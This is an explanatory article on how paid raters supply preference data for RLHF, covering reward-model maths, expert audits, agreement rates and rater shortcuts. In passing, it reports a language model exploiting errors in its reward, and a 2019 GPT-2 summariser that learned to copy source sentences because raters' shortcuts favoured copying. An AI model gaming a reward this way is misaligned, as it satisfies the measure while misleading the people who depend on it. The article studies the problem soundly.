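# Getting careful and honest human feedback for RLHF: pay, recruitment and checks on raters

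## What do raters do in RLHF, and what does the model learn from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what they want, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. The people who make these judgements, usually for pay, are called raters, annotators or labelers. In the standard task, a preference comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two or more responses and says which response is best. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and use that model to train the language model.

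RLHF assumes that each choice reflects a rater's judgement, but a rater can click without reading, and the resulting data looks the same.

### One comparison, from the rater's side

Suppose a user writes that a former landlord has ignored three messages about a deposit, and asks what to do. Response A is warm and 600 words long. It lists five steps and states that the law gives the landlord 30 days to return the money. Response B is a third as long and rather dry. It explains that the deadline depends on where the user lives, asks where that is, and suggests sending a written demand in the meantime.

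To judge this pair carefully, the rater has to work out what the user needs, read 800 words of answer, and look up the 30-day claim, which is true only in some places. The rater then has to weigh A, which is kinder and more complete, against B, which is safer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes some of the instructions that OpenAI gave its raters for InstructGPT, an early language model built with RLHF. Raters looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain. Legal advice was listed as a high-stakes domain, so under these instructions a rater who finds the flaw in A should pick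 B, but one who never looks up the deadline will probably pick A.

Those rules applied to the final evaluation of the models. When collecting training data, the same team had raters put helpfulness first, which gives a rater much more reason to prefer A. The rater therefore has to keep the instructions in mind as well as the two texts.

The InstructGPT raters scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, with ties allowed. The rating screen also showed a timer.

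Careless work is harder to spot when raters compare two responses than when they draw boxes round the cars in a street photograph. A car has clear edges, so a supervisor can check the box at a glance, and a worker who doesn't look at the photograph will put the box in the wrong place. A rater who reads neither response still has an even chance of picking the one a careful rater would have chosen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data, unlike image classification, typically has no "true label", because different people may legitimately prefer different responses. Even the InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

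### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT is still the standard example of how RLHF uses raters' comparisons in training. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three stages, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward. The number should be higher for responses that people would prefer.
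3. The language model produced responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the stage-one model limited how far the language model could go in exploiting errors in the reward.

Training on human feedback had a large effect. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

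Raters take no part in the third stage. The reward model scores responses in their place, and its scores can reflect only the information in their choices. One hurried ranking of nine responses puts 36 pairs into the training set. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so they depend on the raters just as much.

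In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised February 2026), Lambert writes that preference training mostly teaches a language model style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. He notes in the chapter *Preference Data* that the response a rater chooses is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives on the screen.

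The usual link between choices and rewards is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two responses. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

In words, each response gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and A's chance of winning is its share of the total weight. Only the gap between the rewards matters. A little algebra turns the formula into

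ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A winning, so the reward gap equals those log-odds. A gap of 0 means an even split, 0.85 means 70% of people prefer A, and 2 means 88% do.

For each comparison, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice, so training penalises bad predictions. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the total loss is smallest when the reward gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the votes were. In practice a pair may get only one vote, and the network has to estimate the split by pooling evidence from many similar pairs.

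### What guessing does to the reward

That account takes every vote for a considered one. Liu and colleagues relax the assumption with a simple model. Let p be the probability that a careful person, drawn at random from the population, prefers A. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the rater's effort level, the share of comparisons on which the rater judges with care. On the remainder the rater flips a coin. The chance that the rater answers "A" is then

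P("A") = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A to response B, and raters judge carefully on 80% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. The chance that a rater picks A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The reward model fits the log-odds of that choice, which fall from ln(0.70/0.30), about 0.85, to ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66. The reward model still learns that A is preferred, but it underestimates how strong the preference is.

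The loss is not even across comparisons:

| Careful people who prefer A (p) | Reward gap if all judge with care (η = 1) | Reward gap at η = 0.8 | Reward gap at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.97 |

Guessing distorts the votes most in clear cases. On a close call, where careful people would split nearly evenly, it changes almost nothing, since the votes would have looked like coin flips anyway. But at an effort level of 0.8, no response can get more than 90% of the votes on average, however good it is. A dangerous answer that every careful reader would reject gets the same share of votes as one that a tenth of readers endorse. The third stage of training weighs the reward gap against the penalty for drift, so a smaller gap gives a weaker push towards the better response. Experiments are needed to show how much this affects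 the finished model.

Two of the model's simplifications are questionable. It assumes that a rater puts the same effort into every comparison, whereas a tired person is more likely to skip the long and technical ones. It also treats careless answers as coin flips, which cancel out over many comparisons and leave the better response ahead for any η above zero. But if a rater saves effort by always choosing the longer response, the errors all favor longer responses, and a reward model will learn from them that length is good.

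### Care, honesty and competence

A good rating requires competence and honesty as well as care, and the effort level describes only care. In the deposit example, a rater might click A for at least three reasons. A careless rater might not look up the deadline. A careful but less competent rater might look it up, misread a statute and conclude that 30 days was right everywhere. A dishonest rater might know the claim is wrong but choose A to make chatbots give confident legal answers. All three ratings appear in the data as the same "A".

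Liu and colleagues assume that raters have no bad intentions, and attribute poor ratings to exhaustion and lack of expertise. They contrast this with Hao and Duan's 2024 model, in which raters deliberately misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests. Guessing shrinks the reward gap towards zero, whereas a rater who judges carefully and then reports the opposite reverses it, turning the preference probability p into 1 − p and a gap of 0.85 into −0.85. An incompetent rater replaces p with a different probability, which may be above or below a half.

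The remedies differ too. A bonus for effort may get the first rater to check the deadline, but it won't give the second the skill to read a statute. It could make matters worse with the third, who was already working hard.

A rater's honest answer depends on the question, and developers do not always make the question clear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under "evidence", they supply independent evidence about some fact, such as whether a claim is true or whether a community would find a text offensive. Under "authority", they have a say in how the system should behave because they represent the wider population. A rater who personally dislikes Response B but knows that the company would prefer it should choose B under extension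 but may choose A under authority. Coyne finds that the RLHF literature mixes these roles, generally without defending or even distinguishing them. Some of what looks like careless or dishonest rating may therefore come from raters who are sincerely answering different questions.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it drew most of the interest in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial exposure to large amounts of text. It is now used alongside other methods. Lambert lists three kinds of post-training: imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Comparisons are most useful where a program can't check the result, though even there human raters are not the only source of them.

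A language model can also make the comparisons, which is called AI feedback and is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and more than $10, while an AI one costs less than a cent. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, he says that AI feedback has become the default, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In some recent research, people judge the hard comparisons and a model judges most of the others. If developers do the same, raters will make fewer comparisons, and each will take more effort to judge well.

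Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim about human data holds only to the extent that raters' errors are random. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert warns of several biases in human data, including a preference for verbose answers and a tendency to judge a response by its opening.

The other alternative is the rubric, a scoring guide that lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. Lambert's book gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include using engaging language. People write some rubrics and language models generate many, and a model can then score answers against them. According to *JudgmentBench*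 (2026), rubrics and preferences are now the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks without checkable answers. Some studies report better results from rubrics, for instance on following instructions, but direct comparison in expert fields has been limited because few datasets have the same experts giving both kinds of feedback on the same tasks.

Training that uses rubrics can still depend on human raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that learns to write rubrics for long research reports from people's choices between such reports. Human preferences were the primary training signal, supplemented by rewards for format and for quality as judged by a language model. In such a pipeline, careless choices by raters would distort the rubrics themselves.

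Little is publicly known about how many human comparisons go into the leading models, or about the conditions under which raters make them. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the mix of human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public. Developers often buy the data from vendors who organise the raters. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Coyne reports that technical papers often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers chose, instructed and checked their raters as they did. For this reason, the 2022 InstructGPT instructions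 remain a popular public example. Most of the detailed evidence on raters comes from academic experiments and older projects.

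## Why is a preference comparison harder to check than an ordinary label?

A supervisor can check boxes drawn round cars by looking at a sample, but learns much less from a sample of preference comparisons. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Careful people may prefer different responses, so a supervisor who disagrees with a rater's choice has not necessarily found a mistake. A company also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because developers train it on many people's ratings at once.

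### Careful people can choose differently

Liu and colleagues reprint several pairs of responses from HelpSteer, an open dataset, that they themselves found hard to choose between. One prompt asks for the history of the bed. Both answers are long paragraphs that begin with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopies and end with the adjustable bed. One mentions the Industrial Revolution and water beds. The other mentions mats of leaves in caves, Egypt and Greece, but it also has a stray sentence about what "this question" will explore. A rater who read both closely could choose either one.

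Such disagreement is common, and much of it has identifiable causes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. Most came from factors such as response style or an underspecified task, which don't fit the usual assumption that disagreement is simple noise. In another HelpSteer pair, the user asks for tips on attending a seminar, and one response is a numbered list while the other is running prose. The user didn't say which format they wanted, so raters have to decide for themselves.

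Even people who share a standard may apply it differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters chose the best of four summaries. Often every summary had some defect, and the rater had to decide, for example, whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy repetition. The researchers found it hard to label consistently themselves, and noted that the ambiguity made it difficult to spot problematic raters quickly.

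### One rater's work disappears into the pool

If a company can't tell whether a single choice is right, it can't easily judge raters by the finished model's performance either. The results come late, reflect everybody's work and are spread across dozens of different tests. Developers also mix the human ratings with data from other sources, including AI models.

One rater's carelessness can have very little effect on the trained model. Suppose 40 raters, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, contribute equally, and one of them goes from judging every comparison carefully to judging only half of them carefully. The average effort in the pool falls from 1 to 0.9875. For a pair that careful people would split 70–30, the reward gap shrinks from 0.847 to 0.835. A benchmark is unlikely to detect that change, and the company would have to train the model twice to look for it.

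Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried something similar on a larger scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Leaving out the ratings of workers with poorer agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Those workers may have supplied useful information, or the loss of data may have cancelled out the gain in quality.

Developers can partly trace a label's effects, at least as far as the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied a technique that estimates how much each training example affects a model's performance. The researchers used it to detect biases in the labels of preference datasets and to guide non-expert raters towards experts' judgements. However, performance has to be measured on a set of examples, usually ones whose labels the developer already trusts, so a company still needs some trusted judgements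 to use the method on raters.

### What an expert audit can measure

The obvious source of such judgements is an expert. In an expert audit, a senior rater or researcher judges a sample of the comparisons a rater has already done, and the company counts how often their choices match. Liu and colleagues work out what the company can learn about the rater's effort from that count.

As before, a rater with effort level η answers "A" with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2, or ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of careful people who prefer A. Let pₑ be the expert's chance of answering "A". The two people work separately, so the chance that both say "A" is the product of their chances, and likewise for "B". Adding the two products gives

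P(match) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

The last two factors depend on the comparison and on the people's tastes, but not on effort. Liu and colleagues collect them into one number, c, which is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over the audited comparisons. The match rate is then

P(match) = (1 + cη)/2

A rater who always guesses (η = 0) matches the expert half the time on any set of comparisons, while a rater who always takes care matches at a rate of (1 + c)/2. If c is 1, the careful rater matches every time, so the guesser is easy to spot. If c is near 0, both match about half the time and the audit can't distinguish them.

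On some comparisons, taking more care even makes a rater match the expert less often. In the landlord question, the warm answer A contained a doubtful legal claim and the dry answer B did not. If 70% of careful raters still prefer A, while the company's expert chooses A only 10% of the time, then c for this pair is 4 × 0.2 × (−0.4), or −0.32. The careful rater matches the expert 34% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues think raters and experts are unlikely to differ like this on most comparisons, but every such pair in the sample lowers the average.

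The formula also gives a rough idea of how many items an expert must audit. Liu and colleagues do not work through the following example, but it needs only their formula and a standard approximation. Suppose a company wants to distinguish a rater who always takes care (η = 1) from one who guesses half the time (η = 0.5). It accepts a 5% risk of accusing the first and a 5% risk of clearing the second. If m₁ and m₂ are the two match rates, the number of items required is about

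n = [1.645 × (√(m₁(1 − m₁)) + √(m₂(1 − m₂))) / (m₁ − m₂)]²

| What the rater judges | c | Match rate with full care | Match rate when guessing half the time | Items to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image labels, which a careful person gets right 98% of the time | 0.92 | 96% | 73% | about 21 |
| Comparisons on which a careful rater and the expert agree 73% of the time | 0.46 | 73% | 61.5% | about 177 |
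| Near-even comparisons, on which careful people split 70–30 | 0.16 | 58% | 54% | about 1,660 |

In the middle row, the two square roots are 0.444 and 0.487, and their sum times 1.645 is 1.53. The match rates differ by 0.115, so the number of items needed is (1.53/0.115)², or about 177. Most of the difference between the rows comes from the gap in match rates. Halving c halves the gap between the careful rater's match rate and the careless one's, which by itself quadruples the number of items. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the error of any estimate of η based on matches shrinks no faster than 1/(|c|√n).

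A rater who guesses half the time is also fairly easy to catch. For illustration, Liu and colleagues suggest a target of 95% care and a penalty for anyone at 80% or below. With the same 5% risks, telling those two levels apart takes about 190 clear image labels, or about 1,900 comparisons of the 73% kind. Their example rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, so the expert would have to redo nearly two weeks of the rater's work to tell which level the rater is at.

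### How many audits real datasets would need

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many audits four real preference datasets would need. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where most pairs had no clear winner, would need 100 to 500 audited items per rater to reduce the total risk of error to a reasonable level. Skywork would need far fewer, because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

These figures are best cases because they come from a mathematical limit on what any test could achieve, even one that used the true value of p for every comparison. An auditor who knew p could concentrate on the most informative comparisons. A vote against a response that 98% of careful people prefer is strong evidence of guessing, while a vote against one that 55% prefer is hardly any evidence. A real expert doesn't know p, and simply counting matches gives both votes the same weight.

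The estimates of p are also less reliable than they seem, because only HelpSteer's came directly from human scores. UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4's scores. For the other two datasets, Liu and colleagues used probabilities from reward models and corrected them against the recorded choices. Skywork's reward model came from the same project as its dataset, so the preferences in that dataset may look clearer than people would find them. The broad contrast between clear and unclear datasets is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

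Even so, a few hundred audits per rater each week would be very expensive. Liu and colleagues note that a company with enough experts to do this could have them do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts. They propose showing raters some comparisons twice, which requires no experts.

### What published agreement rates show

Companies rarely publish audits of individual raters, but several projects have reported how often people agreed overall. The best-known figures come from OpenAI projects, including the summarisation work of Ziegler and Stiennon, InstructGPT, and WebGPT (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web. Some newer figures come from smaller validation studies. *TaP* (2025) describes a system for generating preference data automatically, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people judge which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *Memory-Aware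 Reward Modeling* (2026) studied what people want from a chatbot that remembers them.

| Project | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Most positive of four story continuations (chance 25%) | Researchers with raters | 44% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four summaries (chance 25%) | Researchers with raters | 38% |
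| | | Researchers with each other | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries (chance 50%) | Researchers with raters, training data | 73% |
| | | Raters with each other, training data | 72% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Comparison of two answers | Among raters and researchers | 74% and 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of several responses, ties allowed | Raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
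| | | A separate group of raters | 77.3% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Better of two responses, or a tie | Raters with each other | nearly 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | More persuasive of two arguments | Raters with each other | 56.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Preferred response, on a five-point scale | The same people three days later | 68.0% |

The 2019 rates look worse than they are, because a person guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time, not half the time, as with two. (The 2019 paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but its appendix gives them as the agreement between pairs of raters.) A fairer measure is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. By that measure, the 2019 researchers scored 48% or 49% with each other. Stiennon's researchers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time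 on a subset of two-way comparisons, scored 46%, so the researchers did about equally well in the two projects. Agreement between raters and researchers, on the same measure, rose from 17% on summaries in 2019 to 54% on that subset in 2020.

Several of these projects report a rate near 73%, which doesn't by itself show how careful the raters were. In the formula for audits, the match rate depends on c and η only through their product, and a rate of 73% means that cη is 0.46. A rater who always takes care on hard comparisons (c = 0.46, η = 1) gets that score, and so does a rater who guesses on half of a set of easy ones (c = 0.92, η = 0.5). When the rate measures agreement between two raters, either of whom may be guessing, effort enters the formula twice and the rate becomes (1 + cη²)/2. In that case, 73% on easy comparisons (c = 0.92) would mean that each rater took care about 71% of the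 time.

High agreement is no guarantee of care either. Two raters who always choose the longer response will agree with each other every time.

To tell whether raters disagree because they are careless or because the items are hard, a company needs to know how often careful people agree on the same items. Researchers' agreement rates are useful for this because researchers have good reason to take care. In the subset that Stiennon and colleagues' researchers labelled most, raters matched researchers 77% of the time, within about 2 points either way, and researchers matched each other 73% of the time, within about 4. This suggests that the pairs were hard and the raters mostly careful. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarisation task, researchers matched each other 61% of the time but raters matched researchers only 38% of the time, so difficulty can't fully explain the disagreement. Those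 raters agreed with one another 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them were mainly checking whether a summary copied the original.

Difficulty alone can change these agreement rates considerably. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Agreement between researchers and raters ranged from 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. A company that gave one rater mostly hard pairs and another mostly easy ones could easily mistake the resulting gap in agreement for a difference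 in effort.

After the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the earlier disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed. But people also persuade each other, so this agreement does not prove that each pair had a right answer that a careful reader would find.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, and the researchers excluded such weak preferences when testing models. The sample is small, and participants could switch to "about the same" on the five-point scale, which makes repeating a preference harder than with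 a two-way choice. Still, an expert checking a rater's answers can hardly expect to agree with them much more often than the rater would when judging the same pairs again.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers more than 40,000 comparisons, reports seemingly higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weighted version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, so the score drops little when two raters both favour A, one strongly and one slightly. The 0.890 therefore can't be compared directly with a plain 73% agreement rate. Agreement in a finished dataset also depends on which ratings its makers removed beforehand.

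A company can avoid part of the problem by auditing several raters on the same comparisons. The value of c should then be roughly the same for all of them, and a rater who matches the expert 73% of the time is taking care twice as often as one who matches 61.5%, whatever the value of c. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, which makes it possible to compare raters this way. But a careful rater whose tastes differ from the expert's has a lower c than the others and will look careless.

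### Is the difference only one of degree?

Many ordinary labels are subjective too. A moderator who decides whether a comment is toxic has no answer key, and colleagues may sincerely disagree. The formula applies here too, with p as the share of careful people who would call the comment toxic. If they split 70–30 and the expert's views follow theirs, c is 0.16, and the company again needs about 1,660 audited items to catch a rater who guesses half the time.

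Evidence on harm ratings supports this objection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often make up an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. They expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. If they are right, a comparison between a good answer and a bad one may well be easier to check than a harm label.

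Their argument also implies that, for either kind of task, low agreement between raters doesn't always mean careless work. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can work carefully and consistently, and they will still disagree. More effort would not make them agree, though clearer instructions might.

Coyne also makes the choice of check depend on the raters' purpose, whether the question is "Is this offensive?" or "Which do you prefer?" If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, it is fair to test them against the designers' answers. Agreement between raters is a sensible measure in that case, and when raters are gathering evidence about a fact. But if raters are meant to represent the public's range of views, or to decide on the public's behalf how a system should behave, a good sample may produce low agreement.

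The objection is therefore right that there is no sharp boundary between comparisons and labels. Tracing one rater is also difficult with image labels, because developers pool those too. This does little harm when the correct label is clear, because the supervisor can check it by looking at the photograph.

Comparisons still tend to be harder to check, because many training pairs consist of two responses from the same model to the same prompt, and these are often alike. Ziegler and colleagues identified similar outputs as the cases where the right answer was least clear, and Stiennon and colleagues' lowest agreement rates were for pairs of this kind. A moderation team, by contrast, receives many comments that are obviously harmless or obviously vile. It can also settle borderline cases by writing a rule, which raises c by bringing the experts and the raters closer together. A developer who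 wants to learn what people prefer has less freedom to write such rules, because they would replace the preferences the developer is trying to collect.

A company can find out how hard its own task is to check by having two careful experts judge the same few hundred items separately. If the experts agree 96% of the time and the raters share their views, about 20 audits will catch a rater who guesses on half the items. If the experts agree only 56% of the time, as the raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* did even after passing two attention checks, catching that rater would take about 3,000 audits.

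## What do raters do when they save effort?

The audit formulas treat a careless answer as a coin flip. Raters can also save effort in other ways, many of which produce more sensible-looking answers.

Survey researchers have studied such habits for decades, because people who fill in long questionnaires also answer one question after another with nobody checking. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that many of them satisfice, which means they settle for an answer that is good enough. A person who answers a question properly works out what it means, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement and finds the option that fits it. Someone who satisfices does all this less thoroughly, or skips the recalling and judging and picks an option that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when a question is hard and when they have less ability or motivation.

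A rater who compares long chatbot answers all day faces hard questions and may have little motivation left. In the landlord example, a rater who satisfices mildly would read both answers quickly and choose A without looking up the 30-day deadline. A rater in more of a hurry might choose A as soon as they see its list of five steps.

### Random clicks and favourite sides

Clicking at random takes the least effort. Raters seldom admit to it, and a single random click looks the same as a careful one, so the direct evidence is mostly anecdotal.

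Always choosing the response on the left is just as quick, and its effect depends on whether the software shuffles the sides. Suppose two responses are equally good, a fifth of the raters always click left, and the rest judge carefully. If response A always appears on the left, it gets 60% of the votes, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41 when there should be none. If the software shuffles the sides for each rater, the left-clickers' votes split evenly and do no more harm than guesses. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the order this way when they asked raters to compare finished models.

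Rating scales allow a similar trick. An early version of the same project asked raters to score each text from 1 to 10. When most scores were 7s and 8s, poor raters could use simple strategies to get past the filter meant to remove them. Someone who entered 7 every time, for instance, would rarely be more than a point away from a careful rater's score.

### Length, layout and tone

Raters can see an answer's length, headings and bullet points before reading a word, and they can notice a confident tone within a sentence or two. Lambert's warnings about verbose answers and strong openings suggest that such cues influence human choices. But a preference for long answers doesn't prove that raters are careless, since longer answers often contain more useful information.

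The same overlap makes the shortcut hard to catch. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and an expert always recognises the better one. A rater who always picks the longer response will match the expert 70% of the time. Under the audit formula, with c equal to 1, that rater appears to take care on 40% of comparisons and guess on the rest, but the rater reads none of the responses, and every mistake favours the longer one.

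Checking facts is often the slowest part of the job, so it is tempting to skip. If the claim is true, skipping the check doesn't change the data. Raters may also lack the time. According to Slashdot, a contract worker for the data company Appen told the US Congress in 2023 that the pace of the work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

### How a summariser learned to copy

In one early project, a shortcut of this kind seems to have shaped the finished model. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using raters supplied by the data company Scale AI. Each rater read a text of up to 500 tokens (a little under 400 words) and chose the best of four summaries. The instructions asked for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately. They treated information that was not in the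 text as a fault, but did not tell raters to penalise copying.

Checking a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase, because the rater only has to spot the same words in the source instead of finding the relevant passage and comparing the meanings. A rater who looked mainly for copied sentences could therefore work quickly and would seldom approve a false summary.

The model came to copy in three steps:

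1. Before training, GPT-2 usually got things wrong. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset and found only 6 accurate in each case. It sometimes copied from the source, however, and then its summaries were accurate, so raters had a reason to choose them.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices, and copied text earned higher rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning made GPT-2 copy more. The researchers sent its new summaries to the raters and retrained the reward model 19 times as fresh choices came in.

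After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries among 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |
| Raters preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
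| Raters preferred the trained model's summary to the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The model copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "hello". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before it was trained on the raters' feedback, so it may not have learned this from them.

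Even careful raters might have favored the copying, because the instructions stressed accuracy and copied sentences are usually accurate. A second model, which learned to imitate human summaries before it received the same kind of feedback, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. It also made many more mistakes, with 11 of 30 summaries accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. Raters preferred the copying model to this one in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons, as they might have if they were judging accuracy carefully.

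Ziegler and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't explain why raters so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, but they inferred this from the results and did not report watching anyone work. Cutting long articles to 500 tokens may also have contributed to the preference. A human summary of the full article could mention something from the missing part, and the instructions told raters to mark that down.

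The quality checks missed the problem partly because the ratings went straight back into training, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's choices by the time Scale identified that rater. Scale also mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. Those questions used summaries from the original GPT-2 and looked increasingly different from the real tasks as training went on, so an observant rater could have learned to recognise them.

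### Answers without an opinion

Some people answer without much thought because they have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and found little relation between the earlier and later answers on several issues. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant.

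Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses to prompts. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their similar pairs. This figure can be higher than the overall 20% if a few consistent raters contributed many of the pairs.

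The 36% for PluriHarms probably overstates the problem. All 673 pairs of ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of the seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful person should rate those differently. The other three are a better test because each pair worded the same request differently. On these, 71% of the pairs of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

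In PRISM, some people scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which those scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: nothing in the text to have an opinion about | 25 | One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion put together on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
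| Measurement artifact: confusion about the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real opinion that has not settled | 1 | A chatbot's agreement that insurrection leaders can't be good people got 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these conflicting cases. They don't show that 57% of all ratings lack an opinion behind them.

Inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm, which is why removing them changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms ratings at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent group rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The paper's results section gives this as the difference between the two groups, but its abstract presents it as the effect of removing the less consistent raters. If the groups are the same size, removing those raters would raise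 the average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

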